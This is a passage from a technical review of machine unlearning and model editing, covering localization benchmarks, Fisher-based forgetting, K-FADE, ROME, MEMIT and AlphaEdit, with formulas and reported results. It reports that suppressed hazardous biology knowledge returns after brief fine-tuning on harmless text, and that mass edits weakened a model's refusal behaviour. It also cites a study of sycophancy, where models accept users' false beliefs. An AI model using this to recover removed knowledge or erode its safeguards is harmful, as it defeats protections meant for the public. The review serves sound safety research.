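Three groups supplied the forget set, and the other three supplied the retain set. In each test, an unlearning method had to remove one kind of data, such as email addresses, for 100 people whose data the model could reproduce, and leave another kind intact for 100 others. The researchers then checked whether the method had mostly changed the forget groups' weights, which make up 15% of the eligible weights. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a random weight from this 15% changed more than a random weight from the rest. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect targeting. They measured change in several ways, including whether a weight moved back toward its value before training on the personal data, and reported each method's best result.

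They tested three existing methods:

- SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted data less likely.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change.
- AlphaEdit, an editing method, changes a few chosen layers.

They compared these with an "oracle" that was given the right weights and could change only those. It used a simple objective that raised the loss on the forget set and lowered it on the retain set. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

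| Method | Forget set: tokens still correct | Retain set: tokens still correct | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

The AUCs hardly changed for the other kinds of data or for the larger model, with SimNPO between 0.512 and 0.516 and the oracle between 0.910 and 0.915.

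SimNPO made the model stop reciting most of the data, but it changed the weights that held the data about as much as all the others (AUC near 0.5). Successfully changing a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that someone has found where it is stored.

The oracle's own AUC is weak evidence because the oracle could only change the right weights. How well its unlearning lasted is a better test. Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's data, then prompted it 200 times to see which forgotten profiles came back. For email addresses, the oracle's models leaked the fewest profiles, while many came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. This suggests that data is harder to recover when it is erased where training wrote it, which would link the two meanings of storage.

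The evidence for that link is mixed. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did, despite its poor targeting. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, with an AUC of 0.500. SimNPO and the oracle also differ in both their training objective and the weights they may change, so differences in their attack resistance or side effects can't be attributed to location alone. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test by 25 to 31 points, and the oracle by at most 1.5. Running the oracle's objective on a random 15% of the weights, and again on all of them, would show how much of its advantage comes from the choice of weights.

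### What LACUNA leaves open

The researchers deliberately made the storage separable. Ordinary training can store a fact in any weight, and the same weights may hold facts about many people. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models. The oracle shows how much it might help to know a memory's location if it has one, but it doesn't show whether memories in ordinary models have one.

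Because the right weights are scattered at random, every large matrix contains about the same share of them. This also makes the test nearly impossible for methods that choose whole modules, since no module is a better choice than another. Such a method could beat chance only by picking out single weights inside a module, and the researchers found no sign of this. AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is therefore weak evidence of whether it would choose the right layer in an ordinary model. The researchers also tried assigning whole attention heads and neurons to each group, and the models memorized the data about equally well. A benchmark built that way would be fairer to these methods.

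None of the methods tested in LACUNA ranks single weights by a diagonal Fisher, as the unlearning method Selective Synaptic Dampening does. LACUNA measures where unlearning changes a model, not whether importance scores find the right weights. It would be simple to test this with the released models by computing each weight's Fisher score on the forget set and calculating the AUC against the known locations. The example with w₁ and w₂ suggests that the AUC would fall well short of 1, because weights that only pass the data on would score high too.

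### Does knowing the location help?

Boglioni and colleagues cite two earlier papers as evidence that the success of editing or unlearning does not depend on choosing the apparently right weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores its internal states piece by piece to see which ones bring back a fact. The layers identified by tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit, and edits elsewhere could also overwrite the fact. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about unlearning from controlled experiments, which found that the set of weights that has to change is not strictly determined.

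These results are expected when weights interact. In the network u = w₂w₁x, changing either weight can change the output, wherever the fact is stored. An edit that works in another layer shows that the best place to change a behaviour can differ from the place that stores it. It doesn't prove that tracing was wrong about where the fact is.

There is also evidence that location matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which parts of a language model to train when removing or replacing facts. Training the parts that look up facts gave changes that held up better when the question or answer format changed, and under attempts to relearn the old facts. Training parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output worked less well. This fits with the earlier findings if the method of localization matters, since the better locations came from a theory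 of how the model recalls facts and not from ranking weights by score.

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) found that, in image classifiers, scores computed from the forget set can help identify which weights to change. Its method, Deletion by Example Localization, resets the parameters that seem most critical to the forget set and retrains them. On three datasets, it did better on measures of forgetting than earlier localized methods and methods that change every weight, and it kept higher test accuracy than the earlier localized methods. Rules that ignore the forget set, such as always choosing the last layers, gave either good forgetting or high accuracy, but not both.

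However, the researchers judged success by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. They compared accuracy on the forgotten examples and tested whether an attacker could tell that the model had trained on them. Both measures use only the model's outputs, and two models can give the same outputs while storing information in different weights. The results support choosing weights by score in practice, but they don't show that the model had memorized the examples in those weights.

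The algorithm that inspired Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' approach, by Maini and colleagues (2023), scores channels, which are groups of weights that together detect one feature. For each example, it multiplies every weight by its gradient, adds up the absolute values within each channel, and resets the highest-scoring channel. It then computes new scores and repeats until the model gets the example wrong. Recomputing the scores helps account for interactions, because a backup channel that scored low at first can score high once the main one is reset. This requires one round of scoring for every channel reset, for every example. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues contrast this algorithm with the localization step of an earlier method, SalUn, which ranks all weights once by the size of their gradients.

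### A thousand weights chosen at once

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) also chose weights in a single step when studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to accept a user's false beliefs. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they asked whether sycophancy shares weights with the useful habit of changing an answer in response to new information. For each of two open models, they collected 512 examples in which the model gave in to the user. They scored each weight by a first-order estimate of how much deleting it would raise the loss on those responses. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, they set the 1,000 highest-ranked of the rest to zero, which is about one weight in ten million and fewer than the number in a single row of one matrix.

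The effect was large for such a small change. On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B changed 37.5% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 57.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B changed 29.4%, down from 51.3%. As a control, deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices left the figures at 57.4% and 50.8%. Most general abilities changed little, although Qwen's MMLU score fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

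However, these weights affect more than sycophancy. Without them, the models also responded less to experts, textbooks and other sources described as reliable, even when the source was right. In Llama, a correct claim from such a source raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 6.14 before pruning, but by only 2.86 afterwards. The researchers never used reliable sources to choose the weights, so they would not have learned this from the scores alone. They conclude that sycophancy and responding to reliable sources partly rely on the same weights. When they selected 1,000 weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third were also in the original set.

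When the sycophancy study's original selection was repeated with newly sampled examples, 70% to 85% of the weights stayed the same. The safety regions may be about equally stable despite their much lower reported overlap, because the two studies report overlap differently. Two sets of equal size that share 80% of their weights have an overlap of 0.67 by the measure Li and colleagues use, and in the earlier example, sets with that pairwise overlap had a ten-way overlap of only 0.29. The comparison is inexact, though, because the sycophancy study resampled the same kinds of questions, while the safety study also changed the source.

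Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore interactions between weights. They computed all scores on the original model and deleted the weights together, without rescoring. In an appendix, they write out the missing cross terms and explain that these aren't guaranteed to be small even when few weights are deleted. The main result doesn't depend on these terms, because the researchers measured the effect of the whole deletion directly. But that measurement doesn't show how the effect divides among the 1,000 weights. A few dozen might account for nearly all of it, or some might matter only when others are missing.

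The random control can't settle this either, because it shows that the choice of weights matters but not whether their effects add up. To test that, one could split the 1,000 weights at random into ten groups of 100, delete each group alone, and compare the sum of the ten changes in loss with the change from deleting all 1,000. Deleting single weights would also work in principle, but many of their effects might be too small to measure reliably. Repeating the test with several random splits would show whether the result depends on the grouping. The comparison should use the loss, because a model's answer changes only when a threshold is crossed, which can make the groups seem to interact even when their effects on the loss simply add up.

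If deleting the weights together did more damage than the sum of their individual effects, some of them would be backups for each other. If it did less, many of them might lie on the same path, like w₁ and w₂, where deleting either weight does as much damage as deleting both.

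## Unlearning with diagonal and structured curvature

A company that says its model has forgotten something could mean three things. The weakest claim is output suppression, meaning the model no longer readily gives the unwanted answers. A stronger claim is that the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the data. The strongest is erasure, meaning the weights contain no information about the deleted data beyond what training on the remaining data would have put there.

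### What each test can support

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) define erasure precisely in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many sets of weights. The paper therefore compares the distribution of weights after training on all the data and then unlearning with the distribution after training on the retain set alone. If the two are identical, nobody can tell from the weights whether the model ever saw the forget set. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, because models with different weights can give the same outputs. In LACUNA, for example, SimNPO stopped a model from reciting most of the personal data while barely targeting the weights that held it.

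| Test | What it measures | What it can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the forget set | Whether the model still gives the answers | Suppression |
| Membership inference | Whether an attacker can tell from the outputs that the model trained on an example | Similarity to a retrained model, if both give the same result |
| Forget quality | Whether the model's answer probabilities differ detectably from a retrained model's | Similarity on those questions |
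| Relearning | How quickly further training brings the knowledge back | Fast recovery is evidence against erasure, but slow recovery is only weak evidence for it |
| Bound on information in the weights | The most that anyone could learn about the forget set from the weights | Erasure, if the bound is small enough |

A model that gets every forgotten example wrong usually doesn't match one retrained without those examples. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a model without 100 images of one class, it still classified about 81% of them correctly, because it had learned from similar images. Unusually bad predictions can also reveal which examples someone asked to remove.

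### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues start with an ideal case in which the loss is quadratic and training has converged. Write L_r for the loss on the retain set and B for its Hessian. Retraining without the forget set would then give exactly the weights

w − B⁻¹∇L_r(w)

This is called a Newton step. In a real network it misses the retrained weights by some error, so the method adds random noise to hide the difference. Noise with covariance Σ raises the loss on the retain set by about ½tr(BΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the error has variance σ² in every direction, the information that remains is at most ½σ²tr(Σ⁻¹). Minimizing the first quantity plus λ times the second gives

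Σ = σ√λ B^(−1/2)

The noise is therefore strongest in directions that matter least to the retained data. Using the diagonal Fisher matrix in place of B, the method changes each weight to

wᵢ + (λσ²)^(1/4) Fᵢ^(−1/4) nᵢ

where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher entry on the retain set and nᵢ is a standard Gaussian random number. If one weight's Fisher entry is 10,000 times smaller than another's, it gets ten times as much noise. In their experiments, the power −1/2 worked better than −1/4, which makes the difference a hundredfold.

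The formula has no Newton step because the researchers found the diagonal too inaccurate for one, although they considered it good enough for setting the noise. It should work better for noise because, if the noise in each weight is independent, the cross terms average to zero and the diagonal alone gives the expected damage to second order. Ignoring interactions is still a limitation, since correlated noise could hide more information for the same damage.

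Without the Newton step, the method relies on the original and retrained weights already being close. The researchers encouraged this by training small image classifiers on other images before fine-tuning them briefly. After a model forgot 100 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, its error on those images rose from 0% to 23.3%, compared with 19.3% for a retrained model, but its error on the retained images also rose, from 0% to 8.0%. Some simpler methods matched the retrained model's error on a forgotten class, but the resulting models relearned the class quickly. After Fisher forgetting, relearning took longer, closer to the time needed by a model that had never seen the data.

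The bound on the remaining information was too loose to show that the 100 images had been erased. It was about 33,400 nats, or roughly 480 bits per image, and one bit is enough to reveal whether an image was in the training data. Computing the bound also required retraining a model, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

Fisher forgetting did much worse in later tests. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. In four tasks, accuracy on the retained data fell to between 1% and 13%, close to guessing, while retrained models scored 73% to 91%. Fisher forgetting also took 10 to 16 times as long as retraining. Golatkar and colleagues had used a smaller version of the same architecture with far less damage, so the architecture alone probably doesn't explain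 the collapse. Too much noise is a more likely cause than missing cross terms, because the cross terms average out for independent noise as long as the quadratic formula holds.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Foster and colleagues proposed a method that changes far fewer weights. Selective Synaptic Dampening first computes each weight's diagonal Fisher entry on all the training data, F_all,i, and on the forget set, F_f,i. It selects weight i if

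F_f,i > α F_all,i

and multiplies each selected weight by

λF_all,i / F_f,i

or by 1 if that ratio is larger. All other weights stay the same. The Fisher entries for the full dataset can be stored, so later requests don't need the original data.

At the settings used in the paper, the method is close to pruning, although the paper describes it as gradual dampening. Most of the ResNet18 tests used α = 10 and λ = 1. With these values, a weight with a ratio of 9 stays the same, while one with a ratio of 11 shrinks to an eleventh of its size, and every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value. For face recognition, the settings were α = 50 and λ = 0.1, so each selected weight keeps less than 0.2% of its value.

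The threshold also limits how much data the method can forget at once. If the forget set is a share p of the full dataset, F_all,i is at least pF_f,i, so the ratio F_f,i/F_all,i can't exceed 1/p. With α = 10, no weight can qualify once the forget set reaches 10% of the data.

To make ResNet18 forget rockets, one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, the method changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, as in a retrained model, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 76.3% to 74.5%. A membership attack identified 2.2% of the forgotten images as training data, compared with 93.4% before unlearning and 1.0% for the retrained model. The method took two minutes instead of the half hour that retraining took.

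Those results support suppression and some similarity to a retrained model, but other tests were less convincing. A ResNet18 retrained without the sea pictures in a broader class still classified 91.5% of them correctly, while the dampened model classified only 75.4% correctly. In a test that removed 100 random images, the attack rate was 72.7% for the dampened model, 74.2% for the retrained one and 75.8% for the original. The original was about as close to the retrained model as the dampened one was, so this test isn't evidence that the method forgot anything.

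The method scores about 190,000 weights separately in the rocket test and shrinks them all at once. Accuracy on other classes stayed good, so the joint damage there was small, but this doesn't show that the scores predicted it. *DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar ratio, with the retain set in the denominator. It sets the selected weights to zero and then trains only those weights on the retain set, which lets them adjust to one another.

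### A fact the model knows too well

A diagonal Fisher score can miss the weights that encode a fact for two reasons. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the log-odds of the correct one, called the margin, is w₁ + w₂. Both weights are 5, so the margin is 10 and the model is 99.995% confident in the correct answer. Removing one weight only lowers its confidence to 99.3%, but removing both lowers it to 50%.

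The Fisher entry for each weight is p(1 − p), about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, where p is the model's confidence. The empirical Fisher entry is (1 − p)², about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Both are tiny because the model is so confident that small changes to the weights hardly affect its output. This is called saturation, and it would happen even if the fact depended on a single weight.

The table compares the actual increase in loss with predictions from the curvature. (The slope isn't quite zero here, but including it would add less than 0.0005 to any prediction.)

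| Weights removed | Actual increase | Diagonal prediction | Full quadratic prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.0067 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Both | 0.693 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |

The prediction for removing one weight is already about 12 times too low, and interactions can't be responsible because only one weight changes. When both are removed, the separate increases add up to only 0.013, and the remaining 0.68 comes from interaction between the weights. The cross term in the Hessian accounts for only 0.0011 of that. Even an exact, complete Hessian gives a prediction about 300 times too low, because it describes the curvature at a margin of 10 and the damage happens near a margin of zero.

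Drawing labels from the model would correct the empirical Fisher's bias, but in this case it would take many draws. The wrong answer would come up only about once in 22,000 draws, and nearly all of the Fisher entry comes from those rare cases. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Averaging over both possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, avoids the need to sample.

Selective Synaptic Dampening uses the labels in the data, so it could easily leave this fact intact. If the two weights had an average squared gradient of just 10⁻⁸ on all the data, each weight's ratio would be 0.2, far below the threshold of 10.

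### Scaling each weight's change in language models

A more recent method avoids choosing a few weights to shrink. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, build on an older idea called a task vector. They fine-tune the original model on the forget set alone and record how every weight changes. Subtracting those changes from the full model, which learned both the forget and retain sets, should remove what it learned from the forget set. It often removes too much else as well, so Cai and colleagues multiply each weight's change by its own factor between 0 and 1. One version uses

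|g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

where g_f and g_r are the weight's average gradients on the forget and retain sets. The other squares both gradients. If a weight matters equally to both sets, either version halves its change.

The paper calls the squared version a diagonal Fisher approximation, but this version squares the average gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients. Gradients with opposite signs cancel in that average, as they do in Adam's stored values, so a weight that matters a lot to individual examples can look unimportant.

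Cai and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns about all of them and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10%. For each forgotten question, the benchmark divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of the right one. Forget quality is the p-value from a test that compares the distribution of these ratios with the distribution for a model trained only on the other authors. A low value means the models differ detectably, while a high value means only that the test found no clear difference.

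The table gives results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. It lists p-values as base-10 logarithms, so −2 means 0.01 and a perfect match scores 0. Utility combines several measures of how well the model retains what it should still know, and is about 0.6 for the retrained model.

| Factor applied to the task vector | Forget quality, 5% forgotten | Utility, 5% forgotten | Forget quality, 10% forgotten | Utility, 10% forgotten |
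| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for every weight | −5.6 | 0.478 | −12.5 | 0.451 |
| 0.5 for every weight | −1.3 | 0.560 | −2.8 | 0.548 |
| Per weight, from gradients | −0.7 | 0.546 | −1.1 | 0.542 |
| Per weight, from squared gradients | −0.3 | 0.553 | −1.7 | 0.548 |

Halving the whole task vector gives more than four-fifths of the improvement in forget quality on this scale, with utility at least as good. Most of the benefit in these two tests therefore comes from making a smaller change rather than from knowing which weights matter. The per-weight factors still help, and when only 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, halving everything made forget quality worse. Cai and colleagues also note that the best uniform factor varies, so finding it requires a search.

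All of these tests measure outputs. They show that per-weight scaling can be useful, but not whether its importance estimates are right or whether it removes the information from the weights.

### Limiting the change on other data

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces K-FADE, which directly accounts for interactions between weights. It looks for the weight change that produces the most forgetting for a given change in the model's predictions on the retain set.

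Let L_F be a loss that rises as the unwanted outputs become less likely, g = ∇L_F its gradient, and d the change in weights. The method uses the KL divergence to measure how much the predictions change. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so it has its minimum at d = 0, where its slope is zero. For small d, it is about ½dᵀGd, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix on the retain set.

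The problem is then to make g·d as large as possible while keeping dᵀGd equal to some limit ε². At the best d, the gradients of these two quantities must point the same way, so g is proportional to Gd and d is proportional to G⁻¹g. The limit fixes the length:

d = ε G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

With the earlier matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it), suppose the forget loss depends only on the first weight, so g = (1, 0). The diagonal step changes only that weight. The full step also changes the second weight to compensate, so the retain loss rises 81% less for the same amount of forgetting, as it did when the first weight was removed.

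The same direction also approximates retraining. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients on the forget and retain sets cancel, so the Newton step from Fisher forgetting becomes w + B⁻¹∇L_F(w). Replacing B with G gives K-FADE's direction if L_F is the ordinary training loss.

K-FADE approximates G with K-FAC or EK-FAC, adds damping, and changes only the feed-forward layers. It can also take several steps, re-estimating G each time. To suppress knowledge, it replaces the usual loss with the negative margin, which avoids saturation. In the example with the two weights of 5, the slope of the usual loss along each weight is only 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ in size, while the slope of the negative margin is always 1.

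McKinney and colleagues tested suppression on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores about 25%. They compared K-FADE with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous text, and ELM, which trains the model toward harmless answers. The last column gives the average KL divergence per token from the original model's replies to 30,000 ordinary instructions.

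| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Change in ordinary replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

K-FADE suppressed the answers about as well as the other methods and changed ordinary replies the least on average, but it did serious damage in places. When asked how a virus enters a cell, a school biology question, the model produced gibberish. The retain set for the biology steps was general Wikipedia text, so the limit on changes did little to protect answers to harmless questions close to the forbidden topic.

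On TOFU, a single K-FADE step gave a forget quality of 0.85 with 10% of the authors forgotten, compared with 0.02 for SimNPO. The researchers tried several step sizes and reported the one with the best product of forget quality and utility, so the result is somewhat optimistic. A model can also have a high forget quality and still differ obviously from one retrained without the forgotten authors. The retrained model scored 0.98 for how closely its answers about the other authors matched the reference text, while K-FADE scored 0.52. K-FADE also gave some garbled answers about the forgotten authors, which a retrained model would not do.

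### Does the fuller curvature matrix help?

The closest earlier method for language models is SOUL, which uses a diagonal estimate of the Hessian. Its forget quality in the same TOFU test was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, and it answered some questions about forgotten authors in unrelated characters. SOUL differs from K-FADE in its loss and training procedure as well as its curvature matrix, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the interactions between weights contribute. The comparisons with RMU, ELM and SimNPO have the same limitation.

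In a more direct test, McKinney and colleagues tried to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget 10% of the TOFU authors in a single step. They computed the step with the identity matrix, a diagonal, K-FAC or EK-FAC, and tested a range of step sizes for each. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both were much better than the diagonal, which reached a high forget quality only by changing the model's other outputs far more.

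This is good evidence that interactions within layers matter for this kind of update. The comparison is imperfect because damping also affects the step. The diagonal and EK-FAC used the same damping, 10⁻¹⁰, but the best value for one needn't be the best for the other. More damping makes a diagonal step more like the identity step, and an intermediate value might have beaten both the identity and the diagonal at 10⁻¹⁰. Tuning the damping separately for each matrix, on more than one model, would show how much of the gap remains. The test also doesn't measure the effect of interactions between layers, which all four matrices ignore.

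### The knowledge comes back

K-FADE doesn't erase the dangerous knowledge. When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr models for only 200 steps, the models regained nearly all of their original performance on the biology questions. Training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore this performance in the models unlearned with ELM and RMU. The K-FADE model held up better against Wikipedia text, but not against biology papers without hazardous content.

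The model recovered after training on general text and harmless papers, which are unlikely to teach it the answers to the dangerous questions, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights. Recovery only after training on the forget set would have been weaker evidence, because the model might have learned the material again. Better curvature estimates made the suppression more precise but didn't erase the knowledge.

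Companies that keep control of their weights have a partial remedy. They can save the difference between the unlearned and original models and add it again after fine-tuning. In tests, this suppressed much of the knowledge again, and K-FADE's update worked better than those from RMU and ELM. It doesn't help if the weights are public, because an attacker can leave the update out.

### What a guarantee would need

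Foster et al. and McKinney et al. both acknowledge that their methods do not formally guarantee removal. One way to get a guarantee is to bound the gradient of the retain-set loss at the unlearned weights. If retraining would reach the minimum of that loss, the gradient there would be zero, so a nonzero gradient shows that the unlearned model has not reached the minimum.

Suppose the loss on the retain set is quadratic, with Hessian H and gradient g at the current weights. A change of d in the weights changes the gradient to g + Hd. The full Newton step, −H⁻¹g, leaves nothing. With only the diagonal D of H, the step is −D⁻¹g, and the remaining gradient is

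r = g − HD⁻¹g = (I − HD⁻¹)g

where I is the identity matrix. This is zero for every g only if H is diagonal. With the earlier two-weight matrix and g = (1, 1), the remaining gradient is (−0.9, −0.9). The diagonal step overshoots and removes just a tenth of the gradient's length. In the layer with 1,000 rectified inputs, a diagonal step along the steepest direction leaves a gradient 318 times as long as the original. This may be why Golatkar and colleagues couldn't use the diagonal for a Newton step, although they don't report how large its errors were.

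Turning r into a guarantee also requires a minimum curvature. If the loss curves by at least μ > 0 in every direction, the unlearned weights lie within ‖r‖/μ of the retrained ones, where ‖r‖ is the length of r. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight then hides most of the difference. By the information bound that Golatkar and colleagues use, an observer can learn at most

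‖r‖² / (2μ²s²)

nats about the forget set from the noisy weights. A larger remaining gradient requires proportionally more noise for the same guarantee, and without a bound on r, nobody knows how much noise is enough.

A guarantee is still possible after a diagonal step, because one can compute the gradient on the retain set directly, without a curvature matrix, and keep training until it is small. The harder problem for large networks is that their loss has flat directions and sometimes negative curvature, so there is no positive lower bound μ on its curvature. The gradient can then be zero at weights far from those that retraining would give. Damping doesn't solve this, because it adds curvature to the matrix in the formula but not to the loss.

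## Model editing and the protection of other abilities

An edit should change one behaviour of a model and leave all others unchanged. If someone edits a language model to answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, they would then check whether it gives the new answer (efficacy, or reliability), whether it still does so when the question is rephrased (generalization), and whether its answers about similar landmarks stay the same (specificity). Nobody can check every other behaviour, so editing methods rely on an estimate of how much a weight change will disturb the others.

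### The least-squares update

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table whose input, the key, encodes a subject such as the Space Needle, and whose output, the value, encodes the information the model stores about that subject. The researchers chose the layer by causal tracing, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* later found that tracing does not predict the best layer to edit.

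ROME averages the layer's input over several texts that end with the subject to get the key k. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer. The layer's weight matrix W currently outputs Wk, so the change D to W has to add the difference, r = v − Wk, which means Dk = r. Many changes satisfy this equation, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the layer's output on other text.

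Let C be the average of xxᵀ over inputs x taken from Wikipedia text. If d is one row of D, the average squared change in that row's output is dᵀCd. For each row, the problem is to minimize dᵀCd while keeping d·k equal to rᵢ, that row's entry of r. This is nearly K-FADE's problem in reverse, since K-FADE fixes the disturbance and maximizes the forgetting. The same reasoning gives

d = rᵢ C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

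ROME's formula uses the full input covariance C, so it keeps every interaction between weights in the same row, but it ignores interactions between rows and with other layers. In K-FAC's terms, it replaces the output-gradient covariance S with the identity. Like SparseGPT, it therefore ignores how later layers would respond to a disturbance. Including S would not change D, however, because once r is fixed, the same D minimizes the disturbance to every combination of outputs. S would matter for choosing v, or if the edit were allowed to miss its target slightly.

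### What a diagonal would cost

Suppose C is the earlier two-weight matrix, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. The key is (1, 0), and the edit has to raise the output for this key by 1. The full formula gives d = (1, −0.9), which disturbs preserved inputs by

1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² = 0.19

Using only the diagonal of C, the formula gives d = (1, 0), and the disturbance is 1. Both edits change the output for the key by the same amount. The edit computed from the full C causes less disturbance because the two inputs are usually similar on ordinary text, so the change to the second weight cancels most of the effect of the change to the first.

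This key is the worst case for the matrix because it lies halfway between the two directions that don't interact, (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the key were either of these, the diagonal would give the same edit as the full matrix.

The penalty can be much larger with more inputs. In the earlier layer with 1,000 rectified inputs, if the key is a typical input, the diagonal edit disturbs preserved inputs about 100 times as much as the full edit. This happens because the diagonal edit changes each weight in proportion to the key, whose entries are never negative, so all the changes push the output the same way on every other input. Keys in gated models can have negative entries, which should make the penalty smaller. A diagonal works much better for pruning the 1,000-input layer if the deleted weights have random signs.

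### Many edits and several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of R are the missing outputs, MEMIT minimizes

‖DK₁ − R‖² + λ tr(DCDᵀ)

where the trace adds up the disturbance over all rows and λ, typically 15,000, sets how much the old knowledge counts. Setting the slope to zero gives

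D = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, starting from the lowest. After changing each layer, it recomputes the keys and the remaining shortfall for the next one. Each layer's edit therefore reflects the edits below it, but the penalty measures each layer's disturbance separately and has no term for how the disturbances combine.

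Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. After editing with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. After ROME made the same edits one by one, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%. ROME's formula protects the text used to compute C but has no term to protect earlier edits.

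### AlphaEdit's projection

*Moir* (2026) describes MEMIT's penalty as a soft constraint and AlphaEdit's projection as a hard one. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) allows only changes that preserve the layer's output on a chosen set of keys. It collects 100,000 such keys from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and builds a matrix P that projects onto the span of the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero. Then DPK₀ = 0 for any weight change D, so even a large projected edit leaves the layer's output on those keys unchanged.

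In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit allows edits along every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate. In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. A cutoff between them would allow only changes of the form (c, −c), so the edit would be (1, −1), with a disturbance of 0.2, close to the minimum of 0.19.

However, the projection may contribute little to AlphaEdit's results. Yang, Fu and colleagues (*FisherEdit*, 2026) found that on Llama-3-8B the default projection matrix P is almost the identity, because only a few dozen directions exceed the cutoff. Removing P hardly changed efficacy, generalization or specificity over most of the range they tested. Changing the strength of AlphaEdit's other safeguard, a penalty on the total size of the change, had a large effect on all three.

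Testing the method without the projection gives much better evidence of whether the projection matters than inspecting its matrix. With 1,000 rectified inputs, a projection that removes only the shared direction has 0.999 in every diagonal entry and −0.001 everywhere else. This is close to the identity matrix, yet the projection cuts the disturbance for a typical key about a hundredfold. Yang and colleagues' comparison covered only the three editing measures, so the projection could still help to protect general abilities.

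Without P, AlphaEdit's formula is MEMIT's with C replaced by a multiple of the identity, plus a term that protects earlier edits. The cruder matrix may work better in long runs because it limits the size of the edit. When C is close to zero in most directions, its inverse allows very large changes in those directions, and small errors in estimating C can do great damage. Ignoring interactions between weights does not cause this problem.

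The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original test with 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. In Llama-3-8B, 99.3% of the edits succeeded, but specificity fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, much as in the original paper. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. Many edits also weakened the model's general abilities and refusal behaviour, which matters if someone edits a model after its safety tests.

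### CrispEdit's projection

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) protects the model's predictions instead of one layer's outputs. It fine-tunes the model on the new facts, but removes from each gradient the directions in which the loss on other text has high curvature.

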